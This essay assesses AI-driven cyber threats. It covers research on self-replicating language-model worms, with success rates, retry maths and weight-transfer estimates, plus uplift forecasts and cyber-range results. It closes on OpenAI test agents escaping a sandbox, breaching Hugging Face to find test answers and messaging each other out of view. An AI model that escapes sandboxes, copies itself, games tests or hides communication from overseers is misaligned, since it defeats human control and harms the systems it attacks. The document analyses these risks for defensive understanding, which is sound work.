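This view's claim about human operators has become harder to defend. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes what Google, in November 2026, reported as what it believes is the first cyberattack with no human involved at any stage. Investigators found a system they named exploit_agent on an exposed server, along with data from victims. The system compared widely used software before and after each patch, worked out which flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. People still built the system, and the victims were mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education, so somebody may have chosen the kind of target. *Attackers breached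 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes a separate campaign in which Chinese-speaking attackers used an automated framework to gain access to, or obtain data from, 10 of at least 19 organisations.

The part about ordinary methods has proved more accurate. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes Google's conclusion that the mechanics of intrusions "remain the same", with attackers getting in through stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Many AI-written exploits also fail. After the makers of the web programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most didn't work.

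Google found that the new frameworks also give up stealth for speed, leaving traffic and code that defenders can recognise. That may not matter much to attackers if they can get in before anyone looks. Owners can take weeks to install a patch, while a system like exploit_agent can start work as soon as the patch is public. The viruses of the 1990s never gained a similar advantage from rewriting their own code.

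They get much of that speed from capable models, so they are weak evidence that low-capability software is becoming more dangerous by itself. When attackers use a commercial provider's model, the provider can cut them off, as Google did with PROMPTFLUX. But exploit_agent also used models that ran locally, which no provider can switch off.

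## Small language models that copy themselves

A worm built around a language model works out a way into each machine it reaches, so owners can't stop it by patching a fixed list of flaws, as they could with earlier worms.

A language model needs far more computing power than ordinary malware. Unlike PROMPTFLUX, which relied on Google's Gemini, the worms in this section use an open-weight model and run it on machines they have captured. The attacker pays nothing for the computing power, and no company can switch the model off.

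In 2026, teams led from the University of Toronto, Palisade Research (an AI safety group in Berkeley) and the AI company Anthropic each built and tested parts of such a worm. None ran a complete worm under realistic conditions, but they left out different parts.

### Earlier tests of copying

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tested whether models could copy themselves without having to break into another machine. Two open-weight models, each with about 70 billion parameters, started a running copy of themselves on a separate file system, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The blog post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* notes that the research had some statistical gaps and that both models were weaker than the best available. In a later test, which Air and colleagues summarise, a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70%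 of the time when it already had access to the target machine. These results mattered mainly because the models did it without a script, since any installer can copy files and start a program.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested a wider range of skills in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. Black and colleagues concluded that the five frontier models they tested were not yet a credible threat, although the models could do many of the tasks and were improving fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, where a pass means at least one success in ten tries. RepliBench scores each task separately, so it doesn't show whether a model can do them all in a row.

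### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues released their worm in a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, which included Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. Every machine had at least one common weakness, such as a known software flaw or a set-up mistake like a default password. The researchers did 15 runs, each of which began with a single copy of the worm and lasted seven days without human help.

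| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the machine's weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Worm started a working copy there | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues also report that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, so it leaves out the machines whose weakness the worm never found. The copies made further copies, for five generations in a typical run and seven at most.

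Only five of the 33 machines were meant to represent computers with a graphics processor, which the model needs. The worm is designed to install the model on any such machine it captures. Its copies on weaker machines are small programs that send queries to a captured machine that has the model, so the worm can also spread to devices that cannot run a language model.

Because the worm can change its own code, the researchers didn't rely on its logs alone. They also checked each machine from outside and counted only the takeovers and copies that both methods confirmed.

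About 44% of break-in attempts succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, the model chose a suitable method but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as a mismatched quotation mark. In another quarter, it identified the kind of weakness the machine had but not its exact location. Better small models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, since developers work hard to improve models' coding. The threat from weak systems therefore depends partly on progress in capability, even though the worm never uses a frontier model.

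The model kept making errors when it installed its own software, so the researchers wrote tools that handled most of the installation and left the model to fix whatever went wrong. With these tools, the copying step worked on 88% of captured machines.

Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm received public information about these flaws while it was running and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, a single document with published instructions was enough. The model discovered nothing itself, and in that sense the worm borrowed its exploits much as WannaCry did. But WannaCry's developers had to build their exploit into the program, while the Toronto worm needed only a new document, which an attacker could supply within hours of a flaw becoming public, long before most owners install the patch.

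### How fast it spread, and what the test left out

The worm needed about five days to reach half the network because each target took hundreds of requests to the model. Slammer infected most of its victims in ten minutes. Five days gives a security team time to respond, but Guan and colleagues expect such worms to spread faster as models and hardware speed up.

The early growth was also roughly linear, whereas the growth equation for simple worms predicts doubling. The worm spread to sixteen machines in five days, or about three a day. At that pace, it would take ten months to reach a thousand machines on a larger network. If it had doubled four times in those five days and continued at that rate, it would reach a thousand in under two weeks.

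The experiment can't show which of these would happen elsewhere, because every copy of the worm sent its model queries to one shared pool of graphics processors. The researchers used a pool because they had 30 processors and wanted to run several networks at once. It probably helped the first copies by giving them more computing power than one captured machine could provide. It may also have slowed later growth, since capturing a machine added no computing power to the pool.

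The shared pool also meant that the worm didn't install its own model during the seven-day runs. Guan and colleagues tested that step separately on machines with real graphics processors, and installation succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Their claim that the worm can sustain itself on stolen hardware therefore rests on two separate experiments. The claim is plausible, but no run showed a worm spreading through the whole network on computing power it had captured.

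The network was also unusually easy to attack. It had no antivirus software, no active firewall and no monitoring, and every machine could contact every other. Well-run companies divide their networks so that one captured computer can reach only a few others. The researchers gave the worm no means of hiding, which would have made it easier to catch on a monitored network.

Every machine in the experiment had a weakness, which may be the most important difference from a real network. If only one machine in ten had a weakness, and the worm spent as long on the secure machines as on the vulnerable ones, it would capture about one machine every three days instead of three a day. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether the worm could find rare targets in a mostly secure network.

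### How much retries help

A worm that fails more than half the time can still capture most machines if it keeps trying. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k attempts all fail, if each is independent of the others, is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a single attempt has a 44% chance of success, at least one of two attempts succeeds 69% of the time, and at least one of five succeeds 94% of the time. Guan and colleagues rely on this effect. When one copy fails to break into a machine, other copies try again, each reasoning from scratch.

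But after a week of retries, the worm had captured only 74% of the machines whose weakness it had found. If its attempts were independent, it would have reached that level after two or three tries per machine. The main reason for the gap is that some machines are much harder to capture than others, so an attempt that follows a failure is more likely to fail. The table compares a network where every machine has a 44% chance of being captured on each attempt with an invented one where half the machines have an 83% chance and the other half 5%. The average chance on a first attempt is the same in both.

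| Attempts per machine | Captured if all are equally hard | Captured if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 69% | 53% |
| 3 | 82% | 57% |
| 5 | 94% | 61% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 70% |

Machines that are hard to break into also distort the 44% figure. The worm stops attacking a machine once it has captured it, so easy machines receive few attempts while failed attempts accumulate on the hard ones. When the researchers gave every machine equal weight, the success rate was 52% for known software flaws and 55% for set-up mistakes. The 44% figure is therefore too low for a first attempt on a typical machine and far too high for a tenth attempt after nine failures on the same machine.

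Attempts also depend on each other because all the copies use the same model and tend to miss the same things. But one success can lead to more, since a password found on one machine may open another.

The formula also affects how to interpret RepliBench results. A model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That may be good enough for a worm that can fail repeatedly without consequence, but not for one that would be caught after a failure.

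Retries also give defenders more chances to detect the worm. At a 44% success rate, capturing 23 machines takes about 50 attempts. If a monitoring system had a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, it would have a 92% chance of noticing at least one, again assuming independence. Nobody was monitoring the Toronto network, so the worm's many failures only slowed it down.

### Palisade's chain of copies

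Air and colleagues at Palisade let the model do more of the copying itself. An agent had to break into a server, install a language model there with the software that lets it act, and get the new copy to answer a request. Each server had one easy weakness and no defences. The smallest model that succeeded, with 27 billion parameters, did so in 16 of 48 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36. With so few runs, the small model's true success rate could plausibly be from 22% to 47%.

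Those rates leave out runs in which a model refused to take part. Counting refusals as failures changes the comparison:

| Model | Working copies | Refusals | Success with refusals counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 4 | 73% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 16 of 48 | 11 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 46 | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 9 of 47 | 77 | 7% |

Refusals offer limited protection when the model is open-weight. Guan and colleagues point out that someone who runs it on their own computer can rephrase a request as often as they like or use software to get around the refusals.

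The Palisade models usually failed at a different stage from the Toronto worm. The 27-billion-parameter model gained full control of the server in 58% of runs but produced a working copy in only 33%. An older 35-billion-parameter model gained control in 36% of runs and never produced a copy. Its successor, the same size, gained control in 81% and produced a copy in 13%. In Toronto, where the researchers supplied the installation tools, breaking in was the harder part. An attacker who can write an ordinary installer could therefore remove much of the Palisade models' difficulty.

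To test whether copies could make copies, Air and colleagues set up four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a different weakness. They gave the 27-billion-parameter model one instruction on the Canadian machine and didn't intervene again. It broke into the American machine and installed itself there, the new copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and that copy did the same to the Indian one. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

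This is the clearest demonstration so far of self-replication in the strict sense, since each copy included the model itself and could make the next copy. It gives little idea of how often such a chain would succeed. In separate trials with the 122-billion-parameter model, the first hop worked in 19% of runs, the second in 9% and the third in 6%. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three hops.

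A real worm could try more than once. For the number of copies to grow, each copy must make more than one other on average before somebody removes it. With a success rate of 33%, that takes more than three tries per copy, and with 6% it takes at least 17. Whether Palisade's models could start an outbreak therefore depends on how many tries a copy gets in that time, which these experiments didn't measure. The worm would also need to find suitable machines. All four machines in the chain had a data-centre graphics processor, which few ordinary computers have.

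Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, but it installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model rather than itself, because Claude's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Its results are a sign of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. The success rate of Claude Opus models rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between the releases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.

### Anthropic's television boxes

A worm that could run on cheap household devices could spread to many more machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested several parts of this idea for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

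The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. They wanted to run a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, which was too large for one box's 4 gigabytes of memory, so they divided the model among the boxes. They did this by hand, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Each box did its part of the calculation and passed the result on. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second.

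At that speed, a 100-word reply takes more than five minutes. Each target in the Toronto study took "hundreds" of requests. If a break-in took 300 requests with 500-token replies, the model would need four and a half days just to write the replies. Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to have a doubling time of days.

A smaller model would fit on one device, but it would be much less reliable. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a 1-billion-parameter model on a household computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and letting it control three devices. The model tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't one of the three and didn't exist. The trial lasted only one evening, but it suggests that a worm's author may have to choose between a model that fits on one cheap device but is too unreliable to plan an attack and a more capable one that needs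 15 devices working together.

Another experiment tested whether a small model could get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types, including a small hobbyist computer and a Mac. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at this task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, though the typical improvement was smaller.

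The notes are a simple form of inheritance, which the polymorphic viruses of the 1990s lacked. The model's weights stay the same, but each copy starts with what earlier copies learned. Improvement is also much faster than through natural selection among random changes, because the model writes down what went wrong. Wrong notes would spread in the same way, so a worm that relied on notes would need a way to discard the wrong ones.

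The test that got the most attention used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to find the machines, copy a model to each and run it. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. GLM-5.2 was too large to run on the imitated devices, so it directed the process from a separate server and installed a model with 8 billion parameters. The copies therefore couldn't have continued the process without that server.

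华尔街见闻 also reports an estimate of the computing power that a large worm of this type would have. Kimwolf, a network built with ordinary malware, had more than two million hijacked devices at its peak, many of them cheap television boxes. Divided into groups of 15, with each group running one copy of the Gemma model, they could run about 133,000 copies. The estimate puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens per second, about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, although 0.39 tokens per second for each group would give only 52,000. Two million hijacked devices would therefore provide roughly the computing power of a few server racks. The main advantage for an attacker would be that nobody could shut them all down at once.

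Slow growth may still be enough on such devices, because their owners rarely clean or update them. To stop a worm that doubled every three days, owners would have to clean each infected television box within about four days on average. A company might clean its office computers that quickly, but most people would never suspect that their television box was infected.

### The end-of-2026 forecast

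Zhou and Freeman predict that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on their test by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate. As of early December, the deadline has not passed.

Whether a small model can copy itself depends partly on the test. In one evaluation, small models could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. Yet Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model had already completed a full cycle in May, on powerful servers that were easy to set up.

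A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have to run on the devices it captured before it could spread through people's homes. A model of that size would have to divide itself among many devices without a researcher's help, and it would then plan attacks at less than one token per second.

### The critics' case

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed the Anthropic study as "engineered to succeed". Nolan reports that he objected that the researchers' software had started the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread and that the target machines required no password. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Zhou and Freeman had said that this open access made their result an upper limit on what would happen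 in practice.

Palisade's study received much the same criticism. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared its test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

On the evidence so far, O'Reilly is right about companies. None of the three studies tested a worm against a working defence. Household devices are different, since Kimwolf shows that millions of them are easy to capture, even without a language model. An attacker can already capture two million television boxes with a much smaller program that spreads faster, so a language model would be worth using mainly on machines that such a program can't get into. Those machines are likely to be better defended, and the model's abilities against them remain untested.

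Kurtzer's claim that nothing replicated itself is correct for the Anthropic test but doesn't apply to all three studies.

| | Toronto | Palisade | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to break in | Yes | Yes | No, the machines needed no password |
| Installed the model that directed the attack | Yes, in a separate test | Yes, with the Qwen models | No, it installed a smaller one |
| Copies made further copies | Yes, up to seven generations | Yes, over three hops | Only with the help of a separate server |

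The instructions to spread matter if the worry is that an AI system will escape on its own initiative, but they matter much less for a worm that a criminal releases, since worms have always spread because the people who wrote them designed them to. Air and colleagues say that they tested only whether models can copy themselves, not whether they tend to.

There is some evidence that language models will try to copy themselves, mostly from artificial situations. Air and colleagues cite one study in which more than half of the language models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of computers and came under operational pressure. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had to convert the same program, with conflicting goals. They attacked one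 another with self-replicating malware, although nobody had told them to. However, the agents were replicating malware rather than themselves, and Claude is far more capable than the small models a worm could carry.

Other experts doubt that a worm could move a language model around unnoticed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports their view that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. How much of an obstacle this is depends on the model's size in bytes, which is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the file four times smaller but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

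| Model | Approximate size | Transfer on an office network (1 gigabit per second) | Transfer from a home connection (20 megabits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 27 minutes |
| 27 billion, 4 bits each | 13.5 GB | 2 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 27 billion, 16 bits each | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 6 hours |
| 122 billion, 16 bits each | 244 GB | 33 minutes | 27 hours |

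"Hundreds of gigabytes" is accurate for the largest model that Palisade's agents copied but not for the small ones. Even 13.5 gigabytes is about 36 million times the size of Slammer, so these worms can't spread at Slammer's speed. Size is a weaker reason to think they can't spread at all, because the attacks themselves are slow. The Toronto worm captured only about three machines a day, and a single break-in on the television boxes could take days, while copying a small model takes minutes or hours.

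Worms can also avoid most transfers of the model. In the Toronto design, only machines with a graphics processor receive it. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, without anyone suggesting it. Such a download may look normal at a company that does AI research, but it would stand out in a dentist's office.

The blog post *Personality Self-Replicators* describes how an agent could avoid transferring the model's weights by copying only its "personality". If the personality consists of text such as instructions and memories, copying it takes almost no time. But the agent still needs somebody else's model, so the provider can cut it off, as with PROMPTFLUX.

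Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, disagrees with the critics. He told the Guardian that the world is "rapidly approaching" a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Palisade's experiments don't show this, since the longest chain reached three easy targets. His argument depends more on how fast models are improving, which the critics don't address. They object that the 2026 tests left out defences, but tests without defences can't show how soon models will be able to get past them.

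### Whether one exists outside the laboratory

None of the three teams reports a worm of this kind in the wild. In June, Guan and colleagues wrote that nobody had previously demonstrated the combination of reasoning, copying and captured computing power. In October, Zhou and Freeman wrote that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Both statements are about research, and neither team surveyed infected machines around the world.

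Attackers have used some of the parts separately. PROMPTFLUX tried to copy itself, and exploit_agent wrote and launched its own exploits, partly with models that ran locally. Google did not describe exploit_agent as a worm. Adding self-copying might not be the hardest step, since the Toronto worm often copied itself with ready-made tools.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists. People noticed Slammer within minutes because its traffic overloaded networks. A worm that doubled every three days would be on only about a thousand machines after a month, and if those were television boxes, their owners might notice only a slower picture.

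## How capable static models cause harm

The worms in the previous section make up for weak skills by acting on their own and trying again. A capable static model can contribute to harm without acting on the world. It can supply a skill that someone needs to do damage but lacks, such as finding a flaw in Windows, and that person carries out the rest of the plan.

Uplift is how much a model increases someone's ability to do harm, and it depends on what that person already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares uplift to adding rungs to a ladder. An explanation of uranium enrichment is useless to someone without centrifuges or uranium, but it might help a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

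### The arithmetic of uplift

A simple formula separates what a model changes from what it doesn't:

expected harm = number of actors × share willing × share able × damage per attack

Suppose 10,000 people have some hacking experience, one in 1,000 of them would release a destructive worm if they could, and 1% are able to build one. On average, 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1 people are both willing and able. If each would cause $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million. If a new model then raises the share who can build a worm from 1% to 5%, the expected harm rises to $500 million, even though the share who are willing and the damage each would cause stay the same.

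The multiplication is valid only if skill and willingness are unrelated, which is doubtful. For each of five groups of attackers, Halstead and Righetti estimated the chance that at least one member would release a data-destroying worm within a year if able to. They also asked cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, for their estimates.

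| Group | Approximate number | GovAI authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about ten, such as criminal gangs | 100 to 1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

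The first two figures are high partly because those groups are so large that somebody in them is likely to be willing. The more skilled groups also have more to lose. A state's worm may hit its own computers or its allies', and a gang's worm may attract more police attention than the money is worth. Conficker, for example, spread so widely that its creators came to regard it as too risky to use. The people able to build such worms have therefore mostly had reasons for restraint, and a model that gives hobbyists the same ability removes some of that protection. Disagreement about criminal gangs is very wide, though, and few past cases could settle it.

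### Why GovAI studied one kind of exploit

Halstead and Righetti wanted to know what would happen if AI made worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which did billions of dollars of damage, easier to build. They concluded that the hardest part is what they call an elite exploit, which has four properties:

- It needs no action from the victim, so the worm doesn't have to wait for somebody to open an attachment.
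- It lets the attacker run any code on a distant machine, including the worm itself.
- It gives at least an administrator's control, which can let the worm destroy backups as well as ordinary files.
- It works on software that more than ten million systems use.

Their argument rests partly on cost. Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly spent almost a year finding the flaw behind EternalBlue and writing the exploit. Ransomware comparable to WannaCry's now sells for about $1,000, and the other software in WannaCry and NotPetya was free. The timing of the attacks also supports the argument. The NSA's exploits leaked in April 2017, and three worms that used them, WannaCry, NotPetya and EternalRocks, appeared before the end of June. EternalRocks used seven of the leaked tools but carried nothing destructive, and its developer shut it down after it attracted press attention.

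But the leak is also evidence that exploits are not the only barrier. Anyone could download the tools, yet only two states used them to build hugely destructive worms before most owners had patched. The rest of the work must also have been hard for amateurs. Halstead and Righetti's estimates of the labour behind WannaCry, excluding the exploit, range from three person-months to about two person-years. A model that could write exploits but gave no help with the rest of the worm would remove only part of the barrier.

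Elite exploits may not be necessary either. Expert reviewers told the GovAI researchers that a worm might combine many weaker exploits, trick users into helping it, or change its own code after release to get around defences. The Toronto worm does something close to the first and third. Halstead and Righetti leave such worms out of their estimates and say that models might enable them before they enable elite exploits. Their figures therefore cover the kind of worm for which frontier skill matters most, and are of little use for judging low-capability adaptive systems.

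### What the survey found

The GovAI researchers surveyed experts and superforecasters twice. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts replied. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and only 4 experts replied.

The respondents compared a baseline, in which AI did not improve further, with a hypothetical scenario. In that scenario, a study finds that frontier AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit alone in three months of full-time work. The default assumption was that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

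Under this scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of total damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti summarise the increase in risk as roughly three- to fivefold. In their separate risk model, which counts only the first major attack of the year, expected damage rises by about $1 billion to $10 billion.

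The model works by multiplying, for each group, the chance that it is able to attack by the chance that at least one member is willing. If the results for the five groups are p₁ to p₅, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The expected damage is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage from one attack. The individual professional hackers alone show roughly why it is in the billions. If this group has a 25% chance of being able to attack and an 85% chance of including someone willing to, its chance of attacking is 21%. If the attack is a worm that does as much damage as NotPetya, $10 billion, the expected damage is $2.1 billion a year.

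This estimate may be too low, because the model treats everyone in a group as equally skilled. A capability of 25% then means a one in four chance that every member is capable, whereas in the scenario a quarter of the members definitely are. The chance that nobody in the group is willing is 0.15. If skill and willingness are unrelated, the chance that nobody in the capable quarter is willing is the fourth root of 0.15, or 0.62. That leaves a 38% chance of an attack, nearly twice the first figure. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate term for the number of actors might have been better.

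The researchers call all their results order-of-magnitude guides. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts, and gave them no chance to discuss their answers. The risk model also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, although defenders can use the same AI skills to find flaws before attackers do. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches, according to CSIS.

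The median respondent thought that either keeping the model on its developer's servers, with safeguards, or giving trusted defenders four months' access before an open release would reduce the risk. Some respondents objected that skilled attackers could get around safeguards. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the table suggests that the less skilled groups are the most likely to include someone willing to attack.

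The median expert expected the assumed level of uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was far better than its predecessors at developing exploits. They don't think their scenario has come true, because when they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards.

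### What frontier models can do in a cyberattack

The ExploitGym benchmark measures the skill that GovAI's argument depends on. In each task, a model receives a report of a real flaw in popular software and must produce a working exploit. This skill appeared quickly in the best models and was almost absent from the rest. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and the remaining combinations of model and software succeeded on fewer than 15 each.

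Breaking into a whole network takes many steps in the right order. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of Mythos solved a simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

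AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with endpoint protection (security software on each machine), encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. Unlike the earlier network, it has no deliberately planted weaknesses. The task was to recover the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research part of the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models did this in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

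| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All twelve runs succeeded, so a true success rate below about 78% is unlikely. The models also formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

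The test made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that one of Windows's built-in password protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A wrongly configured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, a step AISI had meant to require. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time despite these advantages, so they don't explain the improvement between models.

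Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an independent test of the same two generations, shows a similar improvement in attacks against real software and hardware. Success on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Irregular's "Elite" category doesn't correspond exactly to GovAI's elite exploits.

Neither result gives a value for the share able in the uplift formula. AISI tested models acting alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. Still, someone who only has to state a goal and pay $168 needs hardly any skill, so the share able would depend mostly on who could get an unrestricted copy of the model. Open-weight releases therefore matter a lot to GovAI's estimate. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber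 tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model with the skills of GPT-6.2 Astra would appear by about mid-2027.

### A trial of biological uplift

Biology is harder for a model to help with, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill. CSIS describes a trial in which 153 people attempted a multi-stage procedure in a real laboratory, to test whether access to frontier models from mid-2025 helped. The trial found no significant effect of AI on whether they finished.

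A separate study looked only at written plans for producing live virus in a laboratory, known as recovering a virus. Non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with people who had only the internet. This effect is large, but the chance of success rose by a smaller factor, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 1.18, which corresponds to a 54% success rate, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

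Together the two results suggest that a lack of good instructions was not the main thing stopping novices. But the laboratory trial can't show that AI has no effect, because if few people finish such a procedure at all, 153 participants are too few to detect even a doubling of the success rate. For example, if 4 of 76 people succeeded without AI and 8 of 77 succeeded with it, the difference could easily be due to chance. Newer models may also help more than those from mid-2025.

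AI may help experts more than novices, because experts already have the necessary equipment and training. In 2026, researchers used AI models that work with genetic sequences to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. A novice could not have repeated this, because it took specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. Concern about biological attacks is based more on how many people one could kill than on evidence that AI has made one much easier to carry out.

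### Attacks that have happened

The recorded harm from misuse is much smaller than these tests might suggest. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists the main cases. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. In August 2026, suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen has an interest in presenting the danger as urgent, because it sells cybersecurity services to the US government and wants the government to invest faster in AI for attack and defence. The report does not estimate the damage from either case.

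The automated attacks that Google described in November, mostly on French websites, are another example. None of these cases comes close to the $10 billion in damage from NotPetya, and the worst harm from capable models is still a forecast. One reason may be that the most capable models are new and have safeguards. Another may be that spies want to stay unnoticed, whereas worms destroy data openly.

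### When a capable model acts on its own

In the Zero Energy test, the models worked for hours, choosing their own methods and using tools without anyone approving each step. A model that works this way is an agent, and even if its weights stay fixed, it is not static in any sense that matters for safety. It can also cause harm without a malicious user.

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to test the hacking skills of several of its models. According to OpenAI's technical report, it ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off certain safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents could still reach Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in it, used the flaw to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, the public library of AI models, to look for the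 answers to the test.

The breach followed two earlier incidents. In May, agents started using Artifactory to message each other, and one OpenAI team noticed. In early July, agents compromised the server and caused an outage. CSIS says that OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and carried on, and that agents rebuilt their message board within days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks without a safe exit among the conditions behind the agents' behaviour. An agent that has to keep trying a task it can't solve has a reason to look for answers elsewhere.

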